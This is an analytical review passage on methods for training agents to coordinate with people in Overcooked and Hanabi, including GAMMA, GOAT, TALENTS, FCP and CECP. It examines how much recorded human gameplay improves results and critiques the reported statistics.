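| Networks adjusted to human games | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 82.8 | 103.8 |
| Encoder and decoder | 91.8 | 34.1 |

Adjusting both networks gave the best agent in one kitchen and nearly the worst in the other. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting, in which the generator fit the details of a few human games and lost some of what it had learned from the simulated ones. They report only 11 human games for training in Multi-strategy Counter, compared with 37 in Counter Circuit. These counts are hard to reconcile with the 38 and 15 games they list elsewhere, though some games may have been set aside or cut into shorter ones.

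A later experiment supports the overfitting explanation. With a stronger KL penalty during fine-tuning, the version with both networks adjusted performed about as well as the best decoder-only version. A stronger penalty limits how much detail about individual games $z$ can hold, so it should reduce overfitting.

### Searching for difficult partners

GAMMA draws partners at random, so late in training the agent already plays well with many of them. MEP chooses difficult partners more often, but it needs a fixed list of partners to rank. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GOAT, which instead trains a second network to search the latent space for difficult partners.

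This network, called the adversary, could be trained to find the partner with whom the agent scores lowest. Earlier methods built pools of partners with a similar goal, and some of those partners learned to sabotage the game. Such a partner starts with a few moves that serve as a signal. It cooperates if the other player responds as a copy of itself would, and otherwise ruins the team's score.

GOAT keeps the decoder frozen, so the adversary can't teach it to sabotage. It can only choose which $z$ the decoder receives, and the decoder has learned only from agents that were trying to cooperate. But a cooperative pool also contains incompetent players, and an adversary that looks for low scores will find them. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore reward the adversary for regret:

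$$\text{Regret}(z)=J(\pi_z,\pi_z)-J(\pi_A,\pi_z).$$

This is the score the partner gets with a copy of itself, minus the score it gets with the agent. Suppose the generator can produce these four partners in Counter Circuit:

| What the partner does | Score with its own copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes onions over the counter | 160 | 40 | 120 |
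| Carries onions around the loop | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Plates and serves, but never fetches an onion | 0 | 20 | −20 |

An adversary that minimizes the score would choose the partner in the corner, from whom the agent can learn little. One that maximizes regret would choose the partner who passes onions, because the agent could work well with that partner but hasn't learned how.

Each round of training has five steps:

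1. The method draws a random $z$ from the standard normal distribution.
2. The adversary turns it into a new code $z'$.
3. The decoder plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the agent, using $z'$ in both.
4. The adversary learns from the regret, so that codes with high regret become more probable.
5. PPO trains the agent to score better with this partner.

The partner's score with its own copy doesn't depend on the agent, so the agent can reduce regret only by raising the team's score. As the agent improves with one kind of partner, regret with that kind falls, and the adversary can earn more by choosing another. Chaudhary and colleagues plotted the codes the adversary chose during training and saw it move from region to region across the latent space. When they rewarded it only for low scores, it mostly stayed in one region, where the partners included one that stood still in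 a corner. The agent trained this way also did worse with a human proxy than the agent trained with regret.

A frozen decoder can still behave strangely when it receives a code unlike those it was trained on. GOAT limits how far the adversary can move and adds a KL penalty that keeps its codes near the standard normal distribution. The claim that every generated partner is cooperative therefore depends on these limits as well as on the recordings.

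Maximizing regret also leaves out partners who do only part of the job, as the last row of the example shows. A partner who serves soup but never fetches onions scores nothing with its own copy, so choosing it gains the adversary nothing, even though a good teammate could earn many points with it. Some people play this way, and pool-trained agents handled such partners badly in PopGen's tests. The score of a helper trained for that partner, which HSP's training already provides, would be a better standard than the score of two identical specialists. But it would take much more compute, because every new $z$ would need its own helper.

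Chaudhary and colleagues trained the generator on games between MEP agents and used no human games to train GOAT. They used recorded human games only to build the human proxy and the clone that one baseline trained with. In tests with the proxy, GOAT learned faster than the other methods trained on simulated partners and reached higher scores in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter.

They then recruited 40 people, who each played one game with GOAT and one with each of five baselines. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, it was not significantly better than MEP or MEP + GAMMA. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. That is doubtful, because human-adaptive GAMMA had already averaged 10 points more than MEP + GAMMA there, and people scored 157 with HSP in the study by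 Yu and colleagues. The new comparison included neither human-adaptive GAMMA nor HSP, so GOAT's lead is over methods that had not adapted a generator to human play.

The published p-values can't come from a standard test on 40 people's games. For GOAT against CoMeDi in Multi-strategy Counter, the p-value is about $10^{-180}$. With at most 40 games per agent, that would require a difference more than a thousand times its standard error. The calculation must have treated something more numerous than games, such as individual time steps, as independent observations. A 38% improvement may well be real, but these p-values don't measure how certain it is. Participants found GOAT about as frustrating as the other agents.

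### Recognizing a partner's type

In GAMMA and GOAT, the agent has to infer what kind of partner it has. Liang and colleagues tried giving the agent the partner's $z$ as an extra input. In Multi-strategy Counter, this agent reached a higher score than the standard agent without it, but its performance fell as training continued because it had come to rely too closely on details of the encoder's codes.

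TALENTS gives the agent a much coarser description of its partner, as one of a few types. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives a fuller account. The experiments use a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. The agents choose whole tasks, such as picking up a plate, instead of single steps.

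The variational autoencoder also differs from GAMMA's. Its encoder reads the last 50 time steps, and its decoder predicts a player's next 50 actions from the current state and an eight-dimensional vector $z$. Predicting that far ahead encourages $z$ to represent what the player intends to do, since the current state alone is often only enough to predict the next move.

K-means, a standard algorithm, then sorts the codes into $K$ groups. It starts with $K$ centers, assigns every code to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its codes, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To choose $K$, the method compares how close codes are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group.

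For each training game, TALENTS picks a group $c$, favoring groups with which the agent scores badly, and draws a partner from it. The agent knows the group and chooses its action with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s,c)\propto\exp\big(f_a(s)+b_{c,a}\big).$$

Here $f_a(s)$ is the network's usual rating of action $a$ in state $s$, and $b_{c,a}$ is a learned adjustment for that type of partner. An adjustment of 1 makes an action about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. The agent might learn, for example, to wash more plates when its partner likes to cook. The adjustment is the same in every state, which limits how the agent can adapt. Giving the network the partner's type as an ordinary input allows more complicated responses, but it worked less well.

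With a new person, the agent has to infer the type. It begins with equal weights $w_c=1/K$ and compares each type's predictions with what the person does. After an action $a$ in state $s$, it makes two updates:

$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p(a\mid z_c,s)^{\eta},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The first update raises the weight of types that were likely to take the observed action. With $\eta=1$ this would be Bayes' rule, but TALENTS uses $\eta=0.2$, which makes each observation count for less. The second update, called fixed share, takes a fraction $\alpha=0.4$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the types. The agent then acts as if its partner belonged to the type with the highest weight.

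Fixed share lets the agent respond quickly when a person changes strategy. Suppose there are only two types, and each of the person's actions has a probability of 80% under type A and 40% under type B. After many such actions, A's weight settles at about 0.55. If the person then starts to behave like type B, A's weight falls to 0.51 after one action and 0.49 after two, so the agent switches. Without fixed share, the agent would be as slow to detect the change as one that uses the Boltzmann policy distribution.

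The drawback is that each update removes about 40% of the influence of earlier observations, so an action from five updates ago has only about 8% of its original effect. The inferred type therefore describes the person's recent behavior more than any lasting preference. Recent behavior may be more useful to know in a four-minute game where people are still learning.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* tests this by replacing the simulated partner halfway through a game with one that has different preferences. A version without fixed share kept playing as if with the first partner and scored lower in the second half. The paper also cites a guarantee for fixed share, but it limits only how much worse the agent's predictions can be than those of the best sequence of partner types. It doesn't guarantee a good team score, because the agent may predict a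 partner well and still respond badly.

The main simulated test used twelve new partners with preferences for particular kitchen events. These are the scores when the training pool also consisted of such partners:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained directly with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |

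TALENTS did best in two kitchens and tied with direct training in the Ring. GAMMA did worse than direct training in the Ring and Forced Coordination, so replacing a pool with a generator doesn't always help. The directly trained agent did much better in this version of the research than in the first, where it averaged only 90 points in the Ring over three kinds of pool. Li and colleagues had reported a lead of more than 450 points there, and the same average in the later version gives about 180.

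In Forced Coordination, an agent earns nothing with a partner who doesn't do their half of the work. TALENTS made this worse by choosing difficult partners more often, because no agent could score with the most difficult ones. GOAT's regret would be zero for such partners, so combining the two methods might solve this problem.

In a smaller test, TALENTS averaged 606 points, E3T 549 and GAMMA 374. E3T came close to TALENTS, about one and a half standard errors below it, without using a partner pool, a generator or any recordings. The study with people did not include E3T.

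That study recruited 119 participants. Each played three four-minute games in one kitchen, one with each of TALENTS, GAMMA and the directly trained agent, in random order. The agents could act ten times a second, so the researchers slowed them to the human rate of three or four actions a second. Teams scored significantly more with TALENTS than with either alternative (p < .05). Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the directly trained agent for trust and for how smoothly the team worked, but its ratings were not significantly higher than GAMMA's.

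The analysis compared each person's games with one another, so it handled repeated games correctly, but it left out many participants. The published tests have 166 degrees of freedom for the scores and 122 for the ratings, which correspond to about 86 and 64 people in this design. The researchers had removed games by inactive players and survey answers from people who failed an attention check. They don't report whether people were more likely to become inactive with one agent than with another. Such a difference could bias the comparison.

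Neither TALENTS nor the GAMMA agent it was compared with used human games in training. TALENTS learned all its partner types from simulated agents with hand-chosen preferences, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that TALENTS can adapt only to people who play somewhat like those agents. Wang and colleagues, who developed CooT, make a similar objection to an earlier method that matches new partners to ones from training. Recordings of human games could supply more realistic types, since the encoder can process any player's games, but the TALENTS paper does not test this.

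## How much human data these methods use and what it adds

Most methods that use recorded play in Overcooked need less than an hour of it per kitchen. The 2019 recordings, which later studies still use, contain 12 to 17 games of about 1,200 time steps for each standard kitchen, or 36 to 51 minutes of two people playing together. Other methods, including Zhang and colleagues' Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), use no recorded games.

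The table compares what the main methods needed. All of them had a known reward, and all except the offline agent also had a simulator. The Hanabi figures are rough estimates that assume 65 moves and ten minutes per game.

| Method | Human games for training | Time steps | Playing time | Other requirements | People in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone-trained agent, 2019 | 6–8 per kitchen | 7,000–10,000 | 18–25 minutes | 64 hand-designed features | 60 |
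| Clone-trained agent, 2021 | 2–3 per kitchen | 3,000 | 10 minutes | Hand-designed features | 114 |
| Offline agent | About 25 | Up to 30,000 | Up to 75 minutes | 64 hand-designed features | 10 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA, Counter Circuit | Up to 15 | 18,000 | 45 minutes | MEP pool, 100,000 simulated games | 80 in both kitchens |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA, Multi-strategy Counter | 38 (an appendix gives 11) | 15,000 | 38 minutes | The same | 80 in both kitchens |
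| Three-step Hanabi agent | 235,000 | 15 million moves | 39,000 hours | 500 graphics processors for 42 hours | 56, plus experts |
| Penalized self-play, Hanabi | 1,000 | 65,000 moves | 170 hours | Anchor policy | None |
| Penalized self-play, driving | 200 short scenes | – | 30 minutes | Recorded starting positions | None |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | Assumed level of rationality | None |
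| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | List of kitchen events, 42 runs to fill the pool | 60 |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 runs of 1 billion steps | 114 |
| GOAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | MEP pool, generator | 40 |
| TALENTS | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pool with hand-chosen preferences, generator | 119 |
| CECP | 0 | 0 | 0 | Kitchen generator, runs of 3 billion steps | 73 |

### What the recordings cost

The 2019 collection contains 76 games, or just under four hours of play. Each game has two players, so the collection took about eight hours of participants' time. At the $19 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their participants, that would cost about $150. The real cost would be higher because some games are unusable and two strangers have to be online at the same time.

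Strouse and colleagues call collecting human data onerous and expensive, but testing their agents took far more of people's time than recording games did. The tests took 114 participants 31 minutes each, or 59 hours in total. The 25 recorded games took two players about 100 minutes, if they ran at the same speed as the test games. A laboratory that can test its agents with people can therefore usually record a few games first.

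Training without recordings of human play avoids more data collection when an agent has to work in many places, because each new kitchen would need its own recorded games. Recording people in real homes would also raise privacy concerns.

Hu and colleagues easily obtained thousands of hours of Hanabi play from a website where people play for fun. Few tasks have such an archive, and Hu and colleagues name the need for so much data as the main limitation of their method. Dizdarević and colleagues had 147,621 games but released only 3,079, to encourage methods that need less data. The released set has 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. After they set some aside for validation, 1,000 of each remained for training.

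### The case against human data: FCP

The best-known evidence that human games are unnecessary comes from Strouse and colleagues, who found that FCP outperformed a clone-trained agent when paired with real people. The 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens. For each kitchen, the program drew four of five agents at random: FCP, FCP without its earlier checkpoints, the clone-trained agent, a self-play agent, and an agent from a group of 32 that had trained with one another. After every second game, participants rated their preference between their last two partners. They earned ten cents per soup, and the average bonus of $6.74 implies about 3.4 soups per game.

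FCP delivered more soups than every other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and did at least about as well as the others in each kitchen. Its lead over the clone-trained agent had a t-statistic of 7.8 with 1,707 degrees of freedom. That number of degrees of freedom fits about 456 games per agent, which makes the lead roughly

$$7.8\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{456}}\approx0.52$$

standard deviations of the variation between games. By the same calculation, the clone-trained agent led the self-play agent by 0.30. Human data therefore helped, but a varied pool of simulated partners helped more. The analysis also allowed for some participants being better players than others, which the 2019 study did not.

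The agents' use of the pots is further evidence for FCP. In the 2021 study, FCP learned without any human recordings to use the two pots nearly equally, as people did. The difference between its shares for the two pots was 0.11, compared with 0.14 for people. The clone-trained agent strongly favored one pot. Training with a clone therefore doesn't guarantee this skill, although it had looked like a benefit of human data in 2019, when the clone-trained agent learned to use both pots and the self-play agent used only one.

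However, the clone was trained on very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of them for the human proxy, which left about two and a half games for the training partner. They report 12,000 steps per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in 2019, but their figure counts each player's steps separately. Counted that way, the 2019 data comes to 36,000 steps, so their clone had a third as much data as the 2019 clone. They report comparable results from the two clones, but both played poorly in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination.

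The clone-trained agent also practiced with fewer partners, a single clone compared with FCP's 96. A fairer comparison would give both agents equally large pools, one of clones and one of self-play agents. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining FCP's variety of partners with human-like play.

Participants' preferences were also less clear than the scores. Participants preferred FCP to the clone-trained agent, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the agent from the group of 32 (p = 0.003), although the two delivered about the same number of soups. Training with a human-like partner may make an agent more pleasant to play with even when it doesn't raise the score.

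### The case against human data: varied kitchens

CECP combines FCP's varied partners with the varied kitchens that Jha and colleagues used for self-play. Zhang and colleagues used six self-play agents at three stages of training each, which gave 18 partners. Neither the partners nor the coordination agent trained in the five standard kitchens.

Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety without success. CECP adds a prediction task to make the combination work. A network with memory summarizes the game so far as a vector $z_t$. From this vector and the agent's own action $a_t$, the network also predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$. Training maximizes

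$$J(\pi_A)-c\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $J(\pi_A)$ is the expected team score over all partners and kitchens, and $c$ sets the importance of the prediction. The next state depends partly on the partner's action, so the agent can predict it well only if it learns something about its partner. Without the prediction task, agents from separate training runs scored clearly worse together.

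The trained agent also predicted real people's movements better than chance, and its estimates of their skill loosely matched how experienced they said they were. With simulated partners, it used these estimates to choose its actions. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the top pot needed one more onion and the right-hand pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer right-hand pot and leave the partner to bring the other onion. It was more likely to fill the top pot if the partner was weak, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

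In the test with people, 73 participants played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. CECP had a significantly higher average score than each of the other five: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, the self-play agent of Jha and colleagues, and PACE, which rewards an agent for behavior that helps it identify its partner. Participants also rated CECP the most adaptable and least frustrating, and said it got in their way least. FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained in the test kitchens, but CECP had not.

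This is strong evidence that an agent can coordinate with strangers in a new kitchen without any human games. But none of the five competitors used human games either, so the study can't show that such games no longer help. It didn't include a clone-trained agent or human-adaptive GAMMA, although two of its four researchers had worked on GAMMA. It also left out E3T, the noisy-partner method that scored best with people in the study by Jha and colleagues.

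CECP and GAMMA can't be compared indirectly either. Both studies tested FCP, MEP and CoMeDi with people in Counter Circuit, but Zhang and colleagues give the human scores only in graphs, so each new method's lead over these shared baselines can't be compared precisely. Their games also lasted only 200 steps, half as long as the other study's. Because the pots start empty, that leaves time for only a few soups, and the scores mostly measure how well a team gets started.

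### A kitchen where the clone-trained agent did well

GAMMA's study with 80 people included clone-trained agents and agents trained with simulated pools. In Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent scored 23 points less than the MEP agent, which is broadly consistent with the 2021 result. In Multi-strategy Counter, where players choose between onion and tomato soup, it scored 21 points more. Liang and colleagues say this reverses the earlier finding that simulated partners are better.

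The two sets of recordings are similar in size, at about 18,000 and 15,000 time steps, so the amount of data doesn't explain the reversal. But the recordings for Multi-strategy Counter contain more games, each about as long as a test game. A clone could therefore learn from up to 38 openings, compared with at most 15 in Counter Circuit, and this difference matters when the test lasts only a minute.

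The choice of recipe probably matters more. A pool of simulated agents may contain few partners who cook tomatoes, or none, as happened with CoMeDi. A few dozen human games show which recipes people choose and how they react when their partner starts a different one.

An earlier round of tests with people, which Liang and colleagues label outdated, showed the same pattern. In Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent scored 62 and an agent trained with a generator based on FCP games scored 78. In Multi-strategy Counter, the clone-trained agent scored 98 and the generator-trained agent scored 74. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one group of participants.

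Agents could also do well in Multi-strategy Counter without human data. In the main study, the agent that trained with a generator based on MEP games scored 88, and the clone-trained agent scored 85, a difference well within the margin of error. The clone's advantage over MEP therefore shows that the MEP pool lacked something useful, but a generator could supply it by producing new partners from MEP's own agents.

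Training with human games also didn't fix the weakness that Gessler and colleagues found when they left plates on counters. One participant in GAMMA's study complained that the clone-trained agent overlooked the onions they had put on the counter, though people normally use the counters in these kitchens.

### What human games add to GAMMA

Comparing GAMMA with and without human games gives the most direct estimate of their value. In each comparison below, both agents trained with a generator based on the same simulated pool. The version with human games also fine-tuned the generator's decoder on them and shifted its sampling of new partners toward human play. All scores are from games with people.

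| Simulated pool | Kitchen | Without human games | With human games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEP, main study | Counter Circuit | 81.1 | 91.1 | +10.0 |
| MEP, main study | Multi-strategy Counter | 88.3 | 93.1 | +4.8 |
| FCP, earlier round | Counter Circuit | 77.8 | 82.8 | +5.1 |
| FCP, earlier round | Multi-strategy Counter | 74.4 | 103.8 | +29.3 |

In the main study, human games added half a soup per game in Counter Circuit and a quarter of a soup in Multi-strategy Counter. The published standard errors allow a rough test of these two differences. If every game counts as an independent observation, the standard error of the first difference is

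$$\sqrt{2.96^2+2.03^2}\approx3.6,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. For the second difference, the interval runs from about −3 to 13. Human games therefore probably helped in Counter Circuit, but in Multi-strategy Counter the main study can't rule out that they made no difference.

The choice of simulated pool mattered more in that study. Replacing FCP with MEP as the source of the generator's games added 23 points in each kitchen, without any human data.

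The 29-point gain in the earlier round suggests that human games help more when the simulated pool is weaker. With the FCP pool, the agent scored only 74 without human games, which left more room for improvement. However, that round had different participants, and the version that fine-tuned both of the generator's networks scored 40 points less than the agent without human data.

Even the gain of 10 points in Counter Circuit may not come entirely from information about how people play. Fine-tuning the generator and changing its draws could each help by making the partners more varied or more erratic. Training may also have lasted longer, because the paper gives 100 million time steps for agents trained on simulated data and 150 million for those trained on human data, but doesn't specify which number applies to the agent that used both. A good control would fine-tune the generator on the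 same number of simulated games, shift its draws by the same distance in a random direction, and train for the same time.

### What recordings can supply

Whether human games are worth collecting depends on what the simulated partners lack. In Overcooked, self-play teaches basic competence, such as knowing that soup needs onions, without any human data and better than cloning human games does. Yang and colleagues relied on this when they started their human model from self-play.

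Training a competent agent without human data is harder when the reward is incomplete, as it was for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's self-play driving agents. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP may produce poor partners when the reward doesn't match how people approach a task.

Recordings also contain people's typical errors and reactions. Simulation can reproduce some of the errors almost by accident. For example, people often stand still, and FCP's pool already includes passive partners because its untrained and half-trained agents often do nothing useful. Simulation is less likely to produce the reactions that Hong and colleagues' offline agent learned to use.

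A third use of human data is to cover the range of human styles, which depends more on the number of people recorded than on the number of minutes. If a share $p$ of people play in a particular way, the chance that none of $n$ recorded players does so is $(1-p)^n$. For a style used by one person in ten, that chance is about 19% with 16 different players (eight games) and 59% with five (two and a half games).

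Simulated pools can also cover many styles. Carroll and colleagues suggested adding several human models to a pool and argued that each could be inaccurate as long as together they covered what people do.

Finally, recordings can tell the designer how common each style is. Suppose the pool contains partners $\pi_k$ with weights $w_k$, so that training maximizes

$$\sum_k w_k\,J(\pi_A,\pi_k).$$

The weights matter because the agent has to act before it knows who its partner is, and those early moves should suit the most common kinds of people. The weights therefore matter most in short games and with agents that adapt slowly. They would make no difference if one agent could play perfectly with every partner.

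GAMMA's shift toward human play is a simple way to set such weights, but Liang and colleagues combined it with fine-tuning, so its separate effect is unknown. HSP would allow a cleaner test, since one could keep the same partners and draw those with common preferences more often.

### Would more games help?

No published experiment appears to vary the amount of human data and then measure how well the agents play with real people. The clones learned from about eight games per kitchen in the 2019 study and two or three in the 2021 study. In both, agents trained with the clones played better with people than agents trained by self-play, so even ten minutes of human play can be useful. But the studies also differed in their agents, learning algorithms and participants, so comparing them can't establish how much the additional games helped.

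Dizdarević and colleagues come closest in Hanabi, though with human proxies instead of people. They trained best responses to two clones, one that had learned from 1,000 games and one from their full dataset of about 101,000 two-player or 47,000 three-player games:

| Training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone of 1,000 games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a clone of the full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |
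| Off-belief learning, no human games | 21.04 | not tested |

More data helped a lot, especially in the three-player game, where clones trained on the full dataset predicted 51% of human moves, compared with 40% for clones trained on the small one.

Off-belief learning, which uses no human games, has a two-player score between those obtained with the two datasets. If the score rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in data, the best response to a clone trained on about 10,000 games would match off-belief learning. This is only a rough estimate, because two points are too few to establish that pattern.

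The comparison also favors the full dataset, because the proxies used as test partners learned from the same games. The recorded players all followed a written set of conventions popular among enthusiasts, so the extra games partly taught the agent conventions that its test partners were certain to use. The extra games might help much less when the agent plays with someone who has never read those conventions.

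Text can supply some of this knowledge without recorded games. Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. In the two-player game, its average score rose from 5.4 to 9.9 when it received a description of the conventions. In the three-player game, it scored 14.6 with the description, slightly above the 14.0 of the best agent trained on 1,000 games, though DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 test games.

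A similar experiment with people in Overcooked would be feasible. Researchers could train agents with the same method on 0, 4, 16 and 64 games per kitchen, and test all of them with the same participants. If scores vary by 20 to 30 points from game to game, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two agents would require about 250 to 570 games with each. Strouse and colleagues collected about 456 games per agent.

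The smallest datasets would contain only four games, and so at most eight people, whose habits could be unusual. Researchers would have to train several agents on different random sets of four games, or they might mistake the effect of which games were picked for an effect of the amount of data.
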